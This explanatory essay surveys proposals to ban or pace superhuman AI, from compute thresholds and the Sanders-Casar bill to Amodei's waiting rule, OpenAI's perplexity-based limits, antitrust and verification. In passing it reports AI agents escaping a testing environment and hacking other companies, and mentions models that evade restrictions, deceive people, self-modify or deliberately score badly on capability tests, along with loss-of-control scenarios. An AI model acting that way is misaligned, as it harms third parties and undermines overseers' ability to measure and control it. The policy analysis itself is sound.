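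People who disagree about whether superhuman AI is worth having will also disagree about how much harm a ban would do. If superhuman AI would cure most diseases, people would die because of the delay. If it is impossible, a ban that restricted nothing else would do no harm. But a workable ban has to stop developers before they reach superintelligence, so it would also restrict lesser systems that people find useful.

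Some preparations take years, such as finding out where the world's AI chips are. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Mowshowitz argues that companies and governments that have not prepared will either fail to coordinate or have to use much worse means to do so.

Critics often object that attention to superhuman AI distracts from the harms AI does now. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two co-authors raised this objection in March 2023, when an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the largest models. They wanted lawmakers to deal with exploited workers, synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few companies. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested part of the objection in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three online experiments with 10,800 people, reading headlines about existential risk made participants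 more worried about catastrophes but no less worried about immediate harms.

That is good evidence about public concern, but it doesn't show what happens in a legislature, where time is scarce and legislators who spend a session arguing over a ban may pass no law on fraud or discrimination. The objection is weakest against measures that serve both purposes, such as requiring companies to report serious incidents.

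### The Statement on Superintelligence

The shortest proposal is the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers will do it safely and controllably, and strong public support. The statement had 71,390 signatures at an early count, including 5,000 from a petition by the campaign group Ekō, and more than 100,000 before the end of 2025.

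Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) lists Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, among the first signatories of the call. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* counts five Nobel laureates and the two most cited scientists of all time among them. The list shows that concern about superintelligence crosses political lines, but the signatories agreed only to one sentence and may want very different laws.

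Under the second condition, a proof of safety would not be enough by itself. The statement does not specify who would judge whether either condition had been met or how early developers would have to stop. The essay *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence* interprets it as forbidding only actions with a substantial chance of directly creating superintelligence, and argues that any reasonable version would barely affect AI development. But this reading requires someone to recognise the dangerous training run beforehand, and developers who have been surprised by their own models may not be able to do so.

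### The draft international agreement

Scher and colleagues deal with that uncertainty by proposing to stop much earlier. Their draft agreement of November 2025 would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. People could keep using existing models.

Scher and colleagues set the upper limit low as a precaution, because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, four times the limit, and the 100-billion-weight model in the earlier example would take six times the limit.

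A coalition led by the United States and China would check compliance in several steps:

1. Find existing AI chips through sales records, compulsory reporting, electricity use, intelligence work and whistleblowers.
2. Track every new chip from the factory.
3. Require monitoring wherever anyone keeps computing power equal to more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025.
4. Give inspectors physical access, so that they can tell whether the chips are running an old model or training a new one.
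5. Check that permitted medium-sized training runs use only approved methods.

The third step fits the compute limits quite well. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at 16-bit precision. At half that speed, 16 of them would need about four years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. But they would need only two weeks to reach 10²² FLOP, so a small unmonitored group could secretly do training that requires approval.

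The agreement would also restrict research on better AI algorithms, because these would weaken its limits, just as they would weaken Aguirre's caps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls threefold each year, so ordinary home computers would eventually be powerful enough to be dangerous. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such research, so governments could check on them through interviews and whistleblower programmes. They admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea. They also accept that their plan would mean giving up useful AI, end the United States' lead, cause losses in financial markets and create some opportunities for authoritarian abuse.

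Scher and colleagues wrote that a halt must come before anyone trains AI that can substantially automate AI research, because governments would otherwise have to control the use of models as well as their training. METR's assessment of Anthropic suggests that existing models already do a good deal of this research. An agreement signed now would probably need the more invasive controls that Scher and colleagues tried to avoid in their draft.

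### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently in the United States. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports that the bill defines superintelligence as any system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or any system able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The first definition is looser than the usual one, since a system could beat a typical person at most tasks and still be far behind the best people.

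The bill would also immediately pause work on systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations. The pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and clear rules. After that, companies would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. Under the penalties described in the sponsors' earlier summary, Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, people would face up to 20 years in prison and companies would face a "corporate death penalty".

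The most disputed part of the bill concerns "superintelligence precursor characteristics", meaning traits that could lead to superintelligence. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), the bill lists six and would bar anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that displayed even one. They include the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, and getting round restrictions to hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving people, and modifying the system's own functions.

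Reason, a libertarian magazine, objects that this would outlaw today's frontier models. The objection is sound. When announcing the bill, its sponsors themselves described current models as able to hack into computers and automate research. Whether a doubling of Anthropic's pace counts as "greatly" accelerating research is debatable, but the bill also covers systems that merely automate it. A literal reading of the trait of deceiving people would even cover poker programs, which have bluffed professionals for years. Criminal penalties would also apply to people who broke the law recklessly but unintentionally.

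A supporter could answer that outlawing frontier models is the purpose of an emergency brake, and Casar says the bill would not pause all AI. But then the permanent ban would do much of what the sponsors say the temporary pause is for. A better draft would set a measurable level for each trait and let licensed laboratories keep such systems for testing. In November Casar proposed a narrower "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement alone, although Reason points out that the present bill uses that term once and never defines it.

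In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Gary Marcus (2026) rejects a permanent ban by one country but thinks a temporary pause, perhaps of several years, may be necessary. Marcus has long criticized language models, so his position shows that someone can doubt the technology and still want it regulated. Several employees of AI companies endorsed the Sanders-Casar bill, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), but it has little chance of passing in a Republican Congress.

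### Pacing development

Other proposals would let development continue but give people a way to slow it. On 28 July 2026, staff at the leading AI companies published the open letter "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that the signatories ask the US government to help build tools to slow AI development if that becomes necessary. Willison (2026) gives a slightly later count of 1,324 signatories, including Pachocki.

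The letter came a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a testing environment and hacked other companies. It does not call for a slowdown yet, which helps explain why companies could support it. OpenAI endorsed it, saying the world will need to pace AI at some point if acceleration becomes too great. Of the two measures in the earlier calculation, the letter calls for the less demanding one and leaves the other optional.

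Amodei wants AI that is more than a tool. His June essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, describes lawmakers as slow to act. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that he called for mandatory tests for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. He opposes a general pause, but his November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes a law that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the labs and let the government block risky training. The law would also make a lab wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

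The wait would matter more as AI research sped up. If each generation of models took 180 days to produce the next, and work on the next one stopped during the wait, the cycle would take 240 to 270 days and progress would slow by a quarter to a third. If AI had shortened the cycle to 30 days, the same wait would lengthen it to 90 to 120 days, making progress three to four times slower than without the rule. The wait would therefore do little harm if the sceptics are right about self-improvement and have the most effect if they are wrong. In practice it would slow labs less than this, because they could keep working with their older models.

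The waiting rule's effect depends on how the law defines "much stronger." A lab could release ten slightly stronger models in a row without having to wait, unless the law compared each one with the last model that had completed a wait.

Outside testing has a similar weakness. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a framework in which the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation must test models before release. The centre could not block a release, and a company could go ahead if the tests ran past a deadline. The Institute concludes that how well such a rule works would depend on the centre's staff and equipment. Amodei's plan would let the government block releases, but the government would still need enough experts to know when to do so.

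### OpenAI's capability limits

On 30 November Altman and Brockman proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed people. Under the proposal, as described in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people's own abilities grow, and a lab would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each one. The first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Altman and Brockman did not say where to set the first limit, who would check compliance or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules.

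They suggest measuring capability by perplexity, which Pachocki had proposed the week before. Perplexity is a score for how well a model predicts text. For a text of N tokens it is:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the actual next token, and a lower score is better. Suppose a text has four tokens and a model gives them probabilities of ½, ¼, ⅛ and ¼. Their product is 1/256, and the perplexity is the fourth root of 256, which is 4. On average, the model's uncertainty was equivalent to a choice between four equally likely tokens. A better model might give ½, ½, ¼ and ½, for a product of 1/32 and a perplexity of about 2.4.

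Perplexity takes little computation and, unlike most benchmarks, does not require people to keep inventing harder questions. But it depends on how a model splits text into tokens. If another model splits the same text into two tokens and also gives the whole text a probability of 1/256, its perplexity is 16, although it predicted the text equally well. Labs could avoid this problem by scoring the same text per character.

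Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, answered on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's scores and offered to collaborate, but objected that perplexity fails to measure much of what makes a model capable, that labs could easily game it, and that limiting it would push them towards more reinforcement learning. His criticism carries weight because he led the 2020 research showing that prediction error falls steadily as training compute grows.

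Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at programming without making it better at predicting ordinary text, so a lab at the limit could keep improving its agents while their perplexity stayed the same. It could also deliberately make a strong model predict the test text badly. The objection about reinforcement learning is the most worrying, since Pachocki himself warns that training on very hard tasks can undo a model's good character.

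Perplexity is also a strange way to compare AI with people. Shlegeris and colleagues (2022) found in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* that people were worse at this task than even a small model in the GPT-3 family, which was far below human level at most other things. OpenAI's general idea could still work with a different measure. Combining work tests, time horizons and tests of how well people can monitor a model would be harder to game, though labs would argue more about the results.

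### What binds developers now

No federal law in the United States limits how capable a model may be. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework in which the government sees top models up to 30 days before release. But that same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as licensing in practice. Since January 2026, California has required developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to publish safety information and report critical incidents. Large developers must also publish a safety framework and tell the state about catastrophic risks from models they use internally. A broader proposal in Congress, summarised in the Office of Rep. Trahan's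 *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*, is still a draft.

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The trade publication Forkast reports that the Commission has requested information from over 30 AI companies. The Act applies mainly to models that companies put on the European market, so it may not cover a model that a lab uses only for its own research.

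China's AI rules mostly cover services offered to the public. Under measures in force since August 2023, companies whose chatbots could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms with the authorities. They are also responsible for illegal content, and since September 2025 they have had to label AI-generated material. The 2023 measures exempt organisations that develop AI without offering it to the public and set no limit on training compute. They therefore give the state much control over chatbot output but little over a laboratory trying to automate its own research.

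| Rule | Training compute | What applies above it |
|---|---|---|
| Draft international agreement | 10²² FLOP | Approval and monitoring |
| Draft international agreement | 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibition |
| EU AI Act (in force) | 10²⁵ FLOP | Extra safety duties |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (bill) | 10²⁵ FLOP | A pause, then a charter |
| California's law (in force) | 10²⁶ FLOP | Safety and incident reports |
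| Aguirre's proposal | 10²⁷ FLOP | Prohibition |

The highest limit in the table is 100,000 times the lowest. The earlier example model, at 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, would be illegal under the draft agreement but too small to be covered by any of the other rules.

### Regulatory capture

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). He means that a large company is shaping the rules to suit itself and burden its competitors. This danger is real, because a $20 million safety review would be trivial for Anthropic but could ruin a small company.

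Lawmakers can reduce the danger by applying the rules only to the largest training runs, which small companies cannot afford. They can also choose who does the testing. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that, because there are only about five frontier labs, government assessors might be faster and more independent than a new industry of private ones. A company's stake in a rule is a good reason to read the draft closely, but it doesn't show that the rule is bad. Gebru and Bender, who have no frontier lab to protect, also want stricter regulation.

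### Rivalry between companies and states

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the labs to players in the prisoner's dilemma. Each player either slows down or races. The first number in each cell is your result, and higher numbers are better.

| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **You slow down** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **You race** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

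Each player does better by racing, whatever the rival does, so both race and get 2 points, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if both slowed down. A 2-point penalty for racing would reduce its payoff from 4 to 2 against a slow rival and from 2 to 0 against a fast one, so slowing down would be better in both cases. A government can impose such a penalty on companies in its own country, which is a reason to prefer law to voluntary promises. Casar makes a similar point when he says that no other industry sets rules by its own tolerance for risk.

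No government has authority over both the United States and China. Trump told the United Nations in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", and repeated his opposition to what he called a globalist scheme to control AI. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause. If China did not wait too, one 90-day wait under Amodei's plan would use up about half of such a lead, and repeated waits would soon use up the rest.

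The usual reply is to make the rules that would slow development most conditional on an international agreement. The Ban Act would start its pause at once but also require the new department to seek international agreements. Scher and colleagues propose starting with transparency measures and adding restrictions in stages. Testing and incident reports take so little time that a country can adopt them alone. The conditional approach seems right for long pauses, although it lets the least willing country block them.

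### Verification

States will not keep an agreement if they suspect each other of cheating, and they have reason to suspect it. Algorithms are much easier to hide than uranium, and Iraq was secretly trying to build a nuclear bomb in the 1980s even as international inspectors visited its declared nuclear sites.

Inspectors only need to find a secret project before it succeeds, so verification can be imperfect and still work. Suppose they have a 20% chance of finding the project each month. If it takes a year, they have a 93% chance of finding it in time (1 − 0.8¹²). If better algorithms cut the work to three months, the chance falls to 49%. For this reason, Scher and colleagues want to restrict research as well as chips, and they think delay makes an agreement harder to enforce. Large data centres still need specialised chips and a lot of electricity, so verification looks feasible today for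 the biggest training runs, but much less feasible for research.

### Antitrust law

An agreement between labs to slow down could be illegal even if it made everyone safer. American antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding. The society argued that low bids led to unsafe buildings, but the Court rejected the argument that competition itself was dangerous.

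The Associated Press reported in September 2026 that chatbot subscribers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that the company leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement. A company may still slow down by itself, as OpenAI did that month. Companies may also ask the government to set limits by law, in which case they would not need an agreement with each other. OpenAI's proposal for shared limits is therefore more exposed to antitrust claims than Amodei's plan. Congress could exempt safety agreements, but most of the antitrust experts who answered the US Chamber of Commerce in *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption and preferred guidance from regulators.

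### Resilience instead of restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor would rather help society withstand harm than restrict who can build AI. In *AI as Normal Technology* they recommend measures such as reporting incidents, protecting whistleblowers, funding research on risks and strengthening defences against cyberattacks and pandemics. They argue that limiting powerful AI to a few organisations makes society more fragile, because everyone then depends on the same few systems and a single fault can affect them all. They also think drastic measures designed for superintelligence could do harm if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology.

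Most of the proposed rules would be useful whether or not superhuman AI arrives, so sceptics and believers can both support them. These rules also do not require anyone to predict which training run will be dangerous.

Scher and colleagues reply that defenders sometimes lose. It may be much cheaper to release an engineered disease than to protect everyone from it. Even where defenders can win eventually, attackers may first have months in which AI can find flaws faster than people can fix them. Resilience also works only if people survive the first failure and can still respond, but according to the argument from loss of control, they would be dead or unable to respond.

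How far to rely on resilience depends on how capable AI systems become. Resilience suits the incidents seen so far, in which people noticed and repaired the damage. It would be a poor defence against a system that could defeat the defenders, and some tools for stopping such a system, such as a register of large chip clusters, have to be in place before they are needed. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that such a system is coming, so they have less reason to build those tools, but a register would be a much smaller burden than a pause.
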